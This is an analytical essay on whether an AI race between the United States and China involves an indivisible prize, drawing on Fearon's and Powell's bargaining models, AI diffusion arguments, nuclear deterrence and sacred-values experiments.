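The best theoretical support for an indivisible AGI prize comes from work on territory. Fearon's 1995 article discussed land that greatly increases the military strength of whoever holds it, such as the Golan Heights. A state that gives up such land must expect larger demands later, so it may fight rather than concede anything, which makes the land look indivisible. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, as he had just done with the Baltic states. This led to a war that both sides clearly wished to avoid.

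*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models the general problem. Each year, two states redivide a territory. State 1 proposes a division, and State 2 either accepts it or fights a war that eliminates one of them. State 1's chance of winning, p(x), depends on x, its share of the territory the year before. Each concession therefore weakens State 2 for the next round. Fearon proved that State 2 still does not fight over the first concession if p changes smoothly with x, the territory can be divided into pieces of any size, and neither state prefers gambles to certainties. State 1 can then always find a slice small enough that State 2 would rather give it up than go to war.

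In the smooth case there is no war, but State 2 can still lose all its territory. Suppose that each state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. State 1 can then take a slice of c(1 − δ)² every year, where c is State 2's cost of war and δ is again the weight of next year's benefits. If war would cost State 2 the equivalent of one year's benefits from the whole territory and δ is 0.9, the slice is 1% of the territory. Starting from an even division, State 2 gives up the last of its land after fifty years, though fighting was never worthwhile for it. Fearon calls this "salami tactics", a term he borrows from Thomas Schelling.

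Where the process ends depends on how strongly territory affects the odds of victory. If an extra 1% of the territory adds only half a percentage point to State 1's chance of winning, then with the same cost and patience the division settles at 70% for State 1 and 30% for State 2. (It favours State 1 because that state makes all the proposals.) If an extra 1% adds one and a half points, no such balance lasts. State 1 eventually absorbs its rival if it starts with more than 30% of the territory, and shrinks to 10% if it starts with less. (State 2 would not pay the cost of a war to take that last tenth, and the remnant is smaller the more patient the states are.)

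Fearon describes the more sensitive case as one of increasing returns, in which strength helps a state gain more strength. Self-improving AI would presumably work this way, so his model supports the claim that a small lead can end with one side holding everything. But it also shows that this can happen without war, even when the stake is perfectly divisible.

War comes from a sudden jump in p. In Fearon's example, a river runs halfway between two capitals. A state that holds its whole bank can defend itself, but a state that has lost any of it is certain to lose a war. Suppose the states meet at the river and State 1, which has the better army, would win 70% of the time. With the same cost of war and the same patience as before, the whole territory for all time is worth ten years' benefits. War is worth 6 to State 1 (70% of 10, minus 1), and the even division is worth only 5, so it wants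 more land. War is worth 2 to State 2 (30% of 10, minus 1). If State 2 gives up even a strip of its bank, it keeps about half the territory this year and loses the rest next year, which is worth at most 0.5, so it fights. Both states would prefer a permanent division of 65% to 35%, worth 6.5 and 3.5, to war, but State 2 could not trust State 1 to stop at 65%.

A jump alone does not cause this war. If the two armies were equal, war would be worth 4 to each state and the even division 5, so both would stay on their own banks. Fearon's condition is that one state must already be dissatisfied, because it is stronger than its present share reflects, and the other must care enough about the future to resist. In Fearon's model each state loses a fixed amount once by fighting, which matters little to very patient states, so a jump of any size can lead to war. Powell showed that if war instead destroys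 a fraction d of all future benefits, only a jump of at least d/(1 − d) ensures fighting. The jump in the odds must be 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth of the benefits, and 100 points, the largest possible, if it destroys half. As long as the United States and China can both retaliate with nuclear weapons, even a dramatic jump might therefore not be enough for a war. It could still be enough for a race, in which they would lose much less.

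### Where the threshold lies

AI computing power is formally divisible, since two countries could split the world's supply in any proportion. But suppose a country with more than a certain share could overwhelm the other. If that threshold were 70%, every division that gave each country at least 30% would be safe, and they would have plenty to negotiate over. If it were 51%, each would need at least 49%, and a two-point error by inspectors could hide a winning share. The stake is indivisible for practical purposes only if the threshold is very close to parity, which is in effect what people are claiming when they say a small lead would be decisive.

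Peace is also easier to keep across Fearon's river than in an AI race. Territory changes hands only when someone concedes or conquers it, so two satisfied states can stay on their own banks indefinitely. But AI capability grows inside each country, so either could cross a threshold without the other conceding anything. If the threshold is a level of capability rather than a share of computing power, the only stable arrangement is for neither country to cross it.

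Even if the prize cannot be divided, both sides can leave it unclaimed. Relative to the present, in which neither side is supreme, let w be the value of winning supremacy, l the loss from a rival's supremacy, and k each side's cost of racing. A race that each side is equally likely to win is then worth (w − l)/2 − k to each, and leaving the prize unclaimed is worth 0. Both therefore prefer to leave it unclaimed whenever w < l + 2k. If w = 100, l = 100 and k = 20, the race is worth −20 to each side. If l is 0 instead, the race is worth 30 and both will want to run it.

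Katzke and Futerman think that the American argument for racing fits the first set of numbers. Its advocates say that the United States must prevent an adversary from gaining a decisive advantage, not that it should seek conquest. States with that motive that account for the risks of war, loss of control and concentrated power would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races whatever the other does. In the RAND model, a more decisive weapon raises both the gap A − B and the shared cost c. Whether the race becomes a prisoner's dilemma depends on which rises more, and that does not follow from the premise of a decisive advantage.

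### An indivisible good or a shift in power

Fearon's own answer was that a stake of this kind only appears indivisible. If an authority could enforce any agreement between the two countries, it could let one of them build superintelligence on condition that it shared the income and left the other's government and armed forces alone. Both might well prefer this deal to a race. Without such an authority, they cannot make the deal because the winner could later break its word, which is a commitment problem caused by a large and sudden shift in power. On this reading, which is also Powell's, a threshold adds nothing new, because the river and the rising rival create the same problem.

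A defender of indivisibility could make two replies. The first is that the imagined authority contradicts the premise of a decisive advantage, because an authority able to hold the winner to its promises would be stronger than the winner. This is a good reason to expect that no promise made before the race would bind the winner. But it is a claim about enforcement, so it shows that the commitment problem is more severe, not that the prize is indivisible.

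The other reply depends on what the rivals want. If a government seeks income, or safety from its rival, supremacy is only a means, and an enforceable agreement could give both governments some of each. If it wants to be the stronger of the two for its own sake, the prize is indivisible in the original sense, because even a perfect enforcer could not make both governments the stronger one. Advocates of racing mostly give security as their reason, which fits Fearon's answer better, though Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991" suggests that some of them would also like the superiority to last.

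## The case that there is no single prize to win

Two countries cannot both be supreme, but that matters only if AI can make one of them supreme. Some critics of the race doubt that it can. They expect advanced AI to develop gradually and to reach rivals soon after it reaches the leader, and they think most of its value will go to the countries that use it widely. On this view, the racers wrongly believe that the winner will take all, when they are competing for income and influence that they could divide.

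### Invention and use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists, make the fullest case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They distinguish inventing AI methods, such as a new kind of language model, from building products with those methods and from the spread of those products through the economy. Methods can improve suddenly, but products spread only as fast as organisations can change how they work.

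For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric dynamos did little for productivity. Factory owners did not gain much until they redesigned their factories around production lines and retrained their workers. Developing self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers could not safely put many cars on the road before they learned from a few.

Narayanan and Kapoor's figures on AI itself are now old. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The two returned to the subject in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, where the journalist Derek Thompson argued with them about AI's dangers but agreed about the economy. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in jobs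 that had seemed easy to automate. So rapid progress in methods had not yet transformed the economy. These statistics don't rule out a later transformation, because they would look much the same shortly before a sudden change.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that great powers have risen mainly by diffusing general-purpose technologies throughout their economies, and less by dominating the newest industries. In the late nineteenth century, German companies led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading industrial power. Ding attributes this largely to how widely American industry adopted machine tools. China may be thinking along the same lines. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller imagines Chinese leaders content to let the Americans reach AGI first because they expect to copy it and put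 it to better use. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also finds that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

If AI does spread in this way, the winner gains little beyond a head start. Suppose that AGI brings equal benefits every year for thirty years, and that the losing country gets them all six months later than the winner. If the benefits are worth 100 in total to the winner, they are worth about 98 to the loser. In the RAND model of the race by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, each country is tempted to cut corners when (0.5 − x)(A − B) exceeds c. With x at 0.3 as before, the left side is now about 0.3, far below the shared cost c of 10, so neither country has a reason to start racing. The result would change if the head start allowed the winner to grow faster permanently or to shut the loser out.

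The claim that AI progress is gradual is weaker than the claim that AI capabilities diffuse. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI development has a critical point after which people can no longer stay in control, and they say that we could recognise AGI only in retrospect, from its effects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes many accumulating steps that increase a country's power unevenly. In Fearon's model of bargaining over territory, gradual change removes the sudden jump that causes war, but one side can still gradually take everything. To rule that out, the sceptics need to show that the follower keeps catching up.

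### What nuclear weapons leave for the winner

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and has its own dynamics. This is a serious gap, since the argument for a single prize is mostly military. They also admit in their 2026 essay that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt a technology.

Fearon addresses the military argument in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. Before nuclear weapons, a state had to defeat another's army before it could conquer it, so a larger economy and better weapons could eventually bring control. A nuclear state can destroy its enemy's cities even while its own army is losing. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but the United States cannot safely invade it and has not stopped it from developing nuclear weapons. Fearon compares conflict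 before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear states to an auction, in which the advantage goes to whoever will run a higher risk of nuclear war.

AGI would therefore give a state supremacy over a nuclear rival only if the state could use it to destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, or to stop nearly all of them from arriving. Suppose AI gave an attacker an independent 95% chance of destroying each of ten hidden submarines. There would still be about a 40% chance that at least one survived to retaliate. Real attempts would not be independent, because one flaw in the plan could spoil them all and one breakthrough in detection could expose every submarine. Fearon argues that nobody could estimate the odds reliably, because the operation would depend on thousands of steps that nobody could test together beforehand.

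A threatened state could also respond by adding decoys, disconnecting its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks, or choosing its plans by coin toss so that no computer could predict them. If missile defences became nearly perfect, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently partly out of worry about American missile defence. Fearon concludes that AGI would give its owner only limited leverage over states such as the United States and China.

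Military technology also takes time to spread. An AI might design an excellent drone swarm, but a state would still need factories, trained units and thousands of small decisions before it could use one. Fearon suspects that the greatest military advantage may go to whoever uses AGI to make its arms industry far more efficient, which depends more on how well a society is governed than on who had AGI first. This is close to Ding's argument, applied to military advantage, which Narayanan and Kapoor left out.

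Fearon points out several limits to his argument. Better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A state that could find every flaw in its own systems while disabling its enemy's communications might gain a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a while. An AI that could control minds on a large scale would defeat any deterrent, though Fearon thinks such an AI is fanciful.

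Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) has since found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This makes it seem less likely that AI persuasion will level off near the ability of trained people. It does not refute the prediction, though, because people often give to charity willingly, and raising donations is very different from persuading an officer to hand over launch codes.

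*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* responds to Fearon's doubts about defining superintelligence by arguing that a threat may be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as was true of viruses before modern medicine. This is a fair point, but it supports only uncertainty about superintelligence, not confidence that it would defeat a nuclear deterrent. Fearon's case is stronger for the weapons and countermeasures that engineers can already describe. But those countermeasures take time to build, so his conclusion depends partly on how much warning a rival would have.

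### How long a lead lasts

A lead in AI could become decisive in two ways. One level of AI might be so powerful that a country with it could dominate a rival only one level behind, or the leader might pull several levels ahead before its rival could respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think that advocates of racing imagine the first, but that undermining a nuclear deterrent would probably require the second. They consider such a large lead unlikely, partly because some analysts see diminishing returns from additional computing power and data, and partly because a country that feared being left behind might sabotage the leader.

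The strong version of the claim also requires the lead to last. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who lists among the claim's assumptions that AI can accelerate AI research and that, beyond some point, the leader can keep or widen its lead indefinitely. He thinks AI development could plausibly reach that point.

Existing leads look short. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that states could match the most advanced AI within months. They estimated that the best models are at most a few months ahead of those available to the public, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These are broad estimates from an essay, not measurements of each model's lead, and they combine the lead over models offered online with the lead over open-weight models. The difference matters because a rival can keep a model it has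 downloaded, whereas an American company can cut off access to a model it offers online.

Newer comparisons show leading companies close together. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable on Epoch AI's capabilities index and was three points behind on the index from the firm Artificial Analysis. Both companies are American, so this is little evidence of how far China lags, but it does show that being first with one model has not kept competitors from getting close.

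Indexes of this kind compare the models that evaluators can test, but a laboratory may have a better one that it has not released. In autumn 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, according to *Is This the Singularity?*. The true gap could therefore be larger than the public one, or smaller, since a Chinese laboratory may hold models back too. Spies may also narrow the gap without this showing in public scores.

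The short leads of 2026 are good evidence against a decisive advantage now. But even if measured accurately, they are weak evidence about a period of much faster progress, when the same lead in time would give a much larger advantage.

Computing power may matter more than model scores. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, because the main techniques are widely known. Miles Brundage, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, stresses that most advanced AI chips depend on a few companies, including TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands, and he expects hardware to remain a key difference between competitors. Both claims can be true, because a country could match its rival's best model within months and still have far fewer chips to run it on. If AI systems did most research, a country with ten times the chips might run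 ten times as many AI researchers.

The number of chips is not a complete guide either, because better algorithms get more out of each chip. Brundage also notes that companies can hide who controls computing power, for instance by running data centres in another country. The concentration of chipmaking could help the United States and its partners gain a lasting lead.

### AI that helps to build AI

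An intelligence explosion would undermine most of the evidence about short leads, so its early signs matter. *Is This the Singularity?* reports Anthropic's statement that its models wrote 80% of its new code in May 2026. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, urged caution, warning that upcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human capabilities, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that we are arguably seeing the early stages of this process.

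None of this amounts to a self-sustaining loop. Anthropic's figure measures who writes code, not how much faster research goes. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time in a research project. If AI wrote all of it instantly, research would go about 1.4 times as fast, because the other 70%, spent deciding what to try, running experiments and checking results, would take as long as before.

For the process to sustain itself, each improvement in AI would have to lead to another at least as large. If each improvement led to one only 80% as large, the total gain would be five times the first, and then progress would stop unless people added something new. If each led to one 10% larger, progress would accelerate until it ran into some other limit, such as a shortage of chips. We can't tell which of these is happening from the share of code that AI writes. Better evidence would be a rising rate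 of progress while the number of researchers and chips stayed the same.

Narayanan and Kapoor expected automation of AI research to grow gradually, and pointed out that AI development already relied heavily on AI. The rising share of AI-written code fits their view, but it also fits the early part of an intelligence explosion. A government that waited for conclusive evidence might get it only once the leader was pulling away.

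Whether reaching AGI first brings supremacy depends on what the winner is willing to do with its lead, as well as on the technology. Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks advocates of racing what victory would consist of if the United States reached AGI a year or two before China and then let China catch up. A winner that would not attack or coerce its rival, or sabotage its AI programme, would have only a head start.

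### How a mistaken belief starts a race

Governments act on what they believe about the prize. In Fearon's game with yearly instalments, the declining player fought because it expected its rival's chance of victory to jump to 95%, and it would have fought even if that expectation had been wrong.

A government can have a reason to race even if it thinks the sceptics are probably right. In the RAND model, with c at 10 and x at 0.3, a country has a reason to race when it expects the winner to get over 50 more than the loser. Suppose a government thinks AGI may be a single prize, worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, or a shared one, worth 100 to the winner and 80 to the loser. If it puts the chance of a single prize at q, the gap it expects is 20 + 80q, which is above 50 whenever q is above 37.5%.

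One government's belief in a single prize is enough to start a race. Suppose Washington is convinced there is a single prize, while Beijing is sure the prize is shared. If the United States accelerates, the risk of catastrophe rises whatever China does. China then gets 76 by holding back and 80 by accelerating, so it accelerates too. If Beijing is right, each country ends up with 80 instead of the 90 it would have had if both had been cautious. American officials could take China's response as proof that China had wanted supremacy all along.

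Mistaken beliefs about the race can also lead to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that fear of a disarming first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis even if no such strike were possible. Mueller cites Japan, which started a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similar desperation if they faced a decisive defeat in the race. In an extreme example of such beliefs, a Lowy Institute commentary describes the winner's period of monopoly as "near infinity" and fatal for the loser.

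The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) reports that a panel warned against treating US–China competition as a simple or symmetric race. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that American talk of an arms race was about developing models, and that neither country was rushing to adopt AI carelessly. They compared civilian AI to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build the weapons but not the power stations, whose accidents mostly harm the country that has them.

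### Whether better information would end the race

If the belief in a single prize is mistaken, the obvious remedy is to correct it. Unlike in Fearon's problem of private information, neither side is hiding the answer, because nobody knows whether superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence. Washington and Beijing could share everything they know and still both be wrong. Research and experience would help, but some of that evidence will arrive only as AI improves.

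Other beliefs do depend on private information. China cannot see what American laboratories have withheld, and the United States cannot see how well China's military uses the models it has. Either government could gain by misleading the other. If American officials told China that AGI would bring no decisive advantage, Chinese officials would have to judge whether the Americans believed it or only wanted China to slow down. Mueller expects foreign governments to trust actions over words, so the statement would persuade few people while the United States was racing. He advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential. But he admits that companies have strong incentives to oversell it, because large claims attract investment, and that the government has a relatively small voice beside them.

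Even if both governments came to believe that AI would spread, whether they still faced a commitment problem would depend on how it spread. If China could build or copy comparable systems within months, it would not need an American promise to share the benefits, because the United States could not withhold them for long. Neither country would gain much by breaking an agreement to slow down, since a short head start would be worth little. But if China depended on American companies for access, it would share the benefits only as long as the United States allowed it, so it would still have to trust its rival.

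The two governments might also agree that a single prize was unlikely and still race, as the 37.5% threshold shows. Each could accept the sceptics' evidence and reasonably refuse to rely on it for its security. Better information would lower the risk they saw, and strong enough evidence might bring it below the threshold. Until then, each would need some assurance that the other was not racing, which is a commitment problem even though the prize they fear losing may not exist.

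## The case that some stakes resist division because of what people value

Evidence about what AI can do would not end the race if one government wanted to be first for its own sake. In the arguments so far, governments want to lead in AI for income, military power or safety. Some political scientists and psychologists study stakes such as holy places, homelands and national rights, which people value for other reasons. Several conclude that a compromise over such a stake can fail even when both sides would gain materially. If AI leadership has become this kind of stake for Washington or Beijing, a share of the income would not settle the dispute.

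### How shrines and homelands become indivisible

Stacie Goddard, in *Uncommon Ground* (2006), traces indivisibility to the arguments that politicians use. Leaders in a territorial dispute justify their claims in whatever way will win them the most support. If a justification also makes sense to people on the other side, each side can recognise the other's claim as legitimate while they bargain. But leaders who have built their support on justifications that appeal only to their own supporters can no longer admit that the rival has a rightful claim, and the two sides end up with incompatible demands that neither had planned.

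Goddard thinks Ulster became indivisible as politicians competed for support in the dispute over Ireland's right to self-rule. For example, if the island is claimed for a single Irish nation, no part of it can rightfully stay British. Other arguments might have left Ulster divisible. Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009) quotes her list of territories that people wrongly assume to be indivisible by nature, which also includes Jerusalem, Kashmir and Taiwan.

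Ron Hassner looks instead at what worshippers believe. Once believers recognise a divine presence at a place, they regard it as permanently holy. They expect particular behaviour within its boundaries, so two communities with different rules cannot easily share it. Neither can accept another site in exchange, because the holiness belongs to that spot. Even a small intrusion can start a fight over such a place. In 2021 Hamas began firing missiles at Israel after Israeli troops entered the al-Aqsa compound on Jerusalem's Temple Mount, which Muslims call the Haram al-Sharif, though Hamas had other motives too.

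The anthropologist Richard Sosis accepts that shrines are generally indivisible, but argues in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* that sacred lands are different, because believers have an abstract idea of the land that may not match the physical territory. A government can therefore give up territory and leave the idea intact. Israeli governments had proclaimed since 1972 that Gaza was eternally united with Israel, yet Israel handed over Gaza's administration to the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1993 and dismantled its settlements there in 2005.

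### Homelands and the war in Chechnya

Toft (2001), in *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War*, argues that ethnic wars begin when an ethnic group insists on independence and the state refuses to grant it. A group that forms the majority in a region it regards as its homeland tends to demand independence, because it believes it cannot survive as a people without controlling the land. A state with several such groups tends to refuse, even if the land is worthless, because it fears that the others would follow. If either side gives way, they can settle. Toft doubts that side payments solve the problem, since the Algerians, North Vietnamese, Bengalis, Palestinians and Chechens all refused them.

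Moscow feared setting a precedent in both Tatarstan and Chechnya in the early 1990s, but fought only in Chechnya. Tatars made up 48.5% of Tatarstan's population, and 68% of Tatars lived outside the republic. The republic's leader asked for more control over taxes and oil, and signed a treaty with Moscow in February 1994. In Chechnya, 715,000 of about a million people were Chechen. Soviet leaders had deported most Chechens in 1944, and more than a quarter of the deportees had died. Chechnya's leader, Zhokar Dudayev, declared independence in 1991 and refused to give up that claim. Russia sent in troops in December 1994, although Chechnya was a net drain on the Russian budget. Boris Yeltsin later wrote that his security council had unanimously seen secession as the beginning of the country's collapse.

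Toft also compared 237 ethnic groups from 1985 to 1998. Other things being equal, a group that formed a regional majority scored 1.8 points higher on a scale of rebellion, and one living in what it saw as its homeland scored 0.9 points higher. Groups in states with more than two ethnic groups averaged 1.9, so these differences are large. But the number of potential breakaway groups in a state, her measure of the fear of precedent, had no detectable effect. She had little variation to work with, because 91% of the groups lived in states with at least three potential breakaway groups. All the factors together explained 17% of the differences in rebellion.

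She also found that territorial conflicts within states were harder to end. Of the conflicts that stopped between 1989 and 1996, those over territory were three times as likely to end in a ceasefire or stalemate as in a victory or a lasting settlement. Conflicts over who governed were half as likely to end in stalemate as to reach a resolution. This shows that compromise over territory is difficult, but not that the two sides would have rejected every peaceful procedure.

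It is also uncertain whether indivisibility caused the war in Chechnya. According to Boston Review, the head of Russia's Security Council prescribed a triumphant war to rescue Yeltsin politically. The Kremlin also later divided the stake. Chechnya formally stayed in Russia, while its leaders received more authority than those of any other republic, according to The Moscow Times' *Kadyrov's New Ichkeria*. Dudayev's supporters might still have rejected such a deal in 1994. By 2011, according to Carnegie Endowment (2011), two bitter periods of de facto self-rule had disillusioned many Chechens with full secession, so they valued it less than before.

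Moscow's refusal also differs from the Chechens' demand. Russian leaders feared what other republics would do if Chechnya left, and did not treasure Chechnya itself. Their problem resembles Fearon's account of concessions that invite further demands. The Chechens come closer to valuing the stake for itself, though they too spoke of survival.

A long time horizon makes such disputes even harder to settle. Toft writes that while Moscow thought it was fighting its first Chechen war, the Chechens saw the latest phase of a three-hundred-year struggle. Suppose that a territory brings benefits worth 1 a year and that war would cause each side a one-time loss equal to two years' benefits. If each side values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's, the territory is worth 10 in total, and the bargaining range covers 40% of it. If each values next year's benefits at 99% of this year's, the territory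 is worth 100 and the range covers only 4%. The range would almost disappear for people who cared equally about every future generation.

### Offers of money that harden opposition

Psychologists call something a sacred value when people refuse to trade it for material benefits. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested how such people respond to offers. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All opposed the compromises on offer, but some also said their people should never make the trade, however great the benefit. This group included 46% of the settlers, who were asked about land, 54% of the students and more than 80% of the refugees.

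Each participant then read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In the basic version for settlers, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank but would not absorb any refugees. The second version added a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. The third offered no money, but the Palestinians would give up any claim to their right of return. This concession was symbolic, because the basic deal already ruled out the refugees' return to Israel. Palestinians read equivalent deals, one of which offered each family $1,000 a year for ten years.

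The material benefit reduced both anger and support for violence among people who merely had a strong preference, as an economist would expect, but increased both among people with a sacred value. For the second group, the symbolic concession reduced both. The odds that a student would express intense anger or disgust fell by about half, and the odds that a settler would strongly support a violent response fell by three-quarters. The concession did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would work, so it probably did not work by reassuring them about enforcement.

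These results count against offering money, but they also show that opposition to a compromise over a sacred value can soften. Ginges and colleagues say that a sacred value is not infinitely valuable, since people seem able to weigh sacred values against each other and trade one off when two conflict. The survey respondents were not negotiators and faced no consequences for their answers, but leaders sometimes talked the same way. In a 2006 interview, a Hamas spokesman said that Israel should apologise for 1948 before any talks about negotiating over the right of return. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod compared leaders they had interviewed with their publics, and concluded that negotiators could overcome some of these barriers by reframing the issue.

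Unlike land and religion, AGI has hardly any history. But *Emerging sacred values in Iran* (2009), an early study of Iran's nuclear programme, proposed that a new technology can also acquire this kind of value, especially when it touches on sovereignty. In two online experiments for *Sacred values and conflict over Iran’s nuclear program* (2010), Dehghani, Atran and colleagues asked 1,418 Iranians about a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up nuclear energy, and 579 others about the same deal for nuclear weapons. Some participants read that Iran would also receive $40 billion, and others that it would face more sanctions if it refused.

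About 14% of the energy group and 13% of the weapons group said that Iran should not stop, however great the benefits. In the energy group, both the money and the threat of sanctions made these people approve of the deal less and expect more public anger. In the weapons group, neither made a difference. Respondents also linked energy more closely than weapons to national value and to being treated with respect.

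The contrast between energy and weapons is not firmly established. Only 75 people in the weapons experiment held the sacred value, so the experiment could have missed a small backfire effect, and the difference between the two experiments was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Participants were recruited online, 83% were men, and over two-fifths lived outside Iran. Dehghani and colleagues note that although few people held sacred values, those who did felt closer to the regime, which could give them more influence than their share of the population suggests.

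### Where Powell's reply holds and where it fails

Neither Ginges nor Dehghani offered anyone a lottery, which is central to Powell's reply to Goddard, Hassner and Toft. Powell grants that states may bargain harder over some issues than others, but argues that a costless lottery would still leave both sides better off than war, whatever their reasons for wanting the stake.

This argument holds even if states refuse to trade the stake for anything else. In Powell's example, A would win a war 60% of the time, and war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. Suppose both states care first about their chance of holding the territory and consider the destruction only to break a tie. A will then reject any lottery that gives it less than a 60% chance, and B will reject any that gives A more. The range of acceptable lotteries shrinks from between 48% and 68% to exactly 60%. Both states still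 prefer that lottery to war, because it gives them the same chances without the destruction. But agreement is now very fragile, because no lottery can satisfy both if A puts its chance of winning at 61% and B puts A's chance at 59%.

Powell's reply fails when people object to the procedure as well as to the outcome. A nation may accept losing its homeland in battle as a misfortune but regard an agreement to gamble with it as treason. Suppose that for A's people this betrayal is as bad as losing 30% of the territory's value, whichever way the draw goes. A then needs at least a 78% chance of winning the lottery to prefer it to war, and B will concede no more than 68%. No lottery satisfies both, even with perfect enforcement. In this example, that is true whenever A's loss from the betrayal exceeds the 20% of the territory's value that war would destroy.

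The experiments suggest that a symbolic concession could reopen the bargaining range. If B made one at no loss to itself, and it was worth 15% of the territory's value to A, A would accept a 63% chance, and the range would run from 63% to 68%. Offering money would instead raise the minimum chance A would accept if it made the agreement feel more like a sale.

A state may also value its rival's loss. In Fearon's $100 game, with even odds and a cost of $20 each for fighting, a player who cares only about its own money will accept $30. If every dollar the rival ends up with feels like losing 50 cents, each player will refuse less than about $43, so only splits that give each between about $43 and $57 are acceptable to both. If the rival's dollar hurts as much as losing a dollar, each player cares only about its margin over the other. Both will then accept only an even split, which is no better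 for either than fighting.

If the rate rises to $1.50, each player demands at least $54, so no split works. The costless coin toss also fails, because each player now gains more from the damage fighting does to its rival than it loses from the damage to itself. Both players would rather see the $100 burnt than fight over it, so both would accept an agreement to destroy it. One spiteful player is not enough to rule out every split, because that requires the two players' rates, multiplied together, to exceed 1. A player who counts each of the rival's dollars as a $3 loss can still reach a split with one who counts each as a 20-cent loss.

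The purest case of an indivisible stake is rank. Suppose two states care only about which of them comes first. First place is worth 100 to each state and second place nothing, and neither state counts the money or lives lost in the contest. An even contest is worth 50 to each, and so is a coin toss for first place, so neither gains by settling. Side payments do not help, because money does not change the order. Powell's condition that fighting must be costly fails because neither side values anything that fighting destroys. The states could still avoid the contest if they can agree to stay level. Both would prefer parity if they valued a tie at more than 50, but not if they saw a tie as a kind of defeat.

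Few governments care only about rank, and even a small additional concern changes the result. If two evenly matched states race and there is a one-in-ten chance of a disaster that leaves neither first, each has only a 45% chance of finishing first. Both then prefer any lottery that gives them a better chance than that. Enforcement remains a severe obstacle, because the winner has nothing to give that the loser wants.

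### What Washington and Beijing appear to value in AI

Governments can mean several things when they say that they must not lose the AI race, and two countries can have some of these things at once but not others. Both can have sovereignty, since each can run its own systems under its own laws whatever the other does. But concern for sovereignty may rule out some bargains. If China were offered American AI services in return for not building its own, its government might react as some Iranians did to the $40 billion, because the offer would put a price on independence. Intrusive inspections could cause similar offence. A limit that binds both countries equally would be easier to defend at home than a payment to one of them.

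Regime survival is more urgent, and a government may refuse to trade it for anything, but both governments can survive. Suppose that an even race gives each a 50% chance of survival, because the winner would bring down the loser, while an imperfect agreement to stay level gives each a 90% chance. Two governments that put survival above everything else would both prefer the agreement, but each doubts that the other will keep it. The obstacle is therefore a commitment problem, and the bargaining range remains wide.

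Ideology could make stakes harder to divide through Goddard's mechanism. If American leaders justify their lead by saying that they must keep AI out of the hands of authoritarian states, the Chinese Communist Party cannot accept that justification without condemning itself. Both sides can, however, claim safety from attack and recognise the other's claim. Amodei's call for a coalition of democracies with lasting military superiority combines the ideological and security arguments. Public arguments that the other side cannot accept could narrow what later negotiators can agree to, even if the leaders who make them now care mainly about security.

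National primacy is the only one of these aims that two countries cannot both achieve, and officials speak of it. Trump's remark that whoever wins superintelligence wins is phrased as a claim about rank, as is Bessent's talk of a competition for supremacy. In 2017, China's government set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That is also a goal of rank, though a country could reach it without disarming or subduing anyone.

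Such statements are poor evidence of what the speakers would refuse. Leaders gain from sounding determined because it may make a foreign rival yield and it wins votes and budgets at home. Sosis observes that most people who profess extreme commitment to sacred land don't act with matching zeal, and the Israeli promises about Gaza show that governments can also back down after using the word "eternal". But a leader who repeats a claim for years may convince the public of it.

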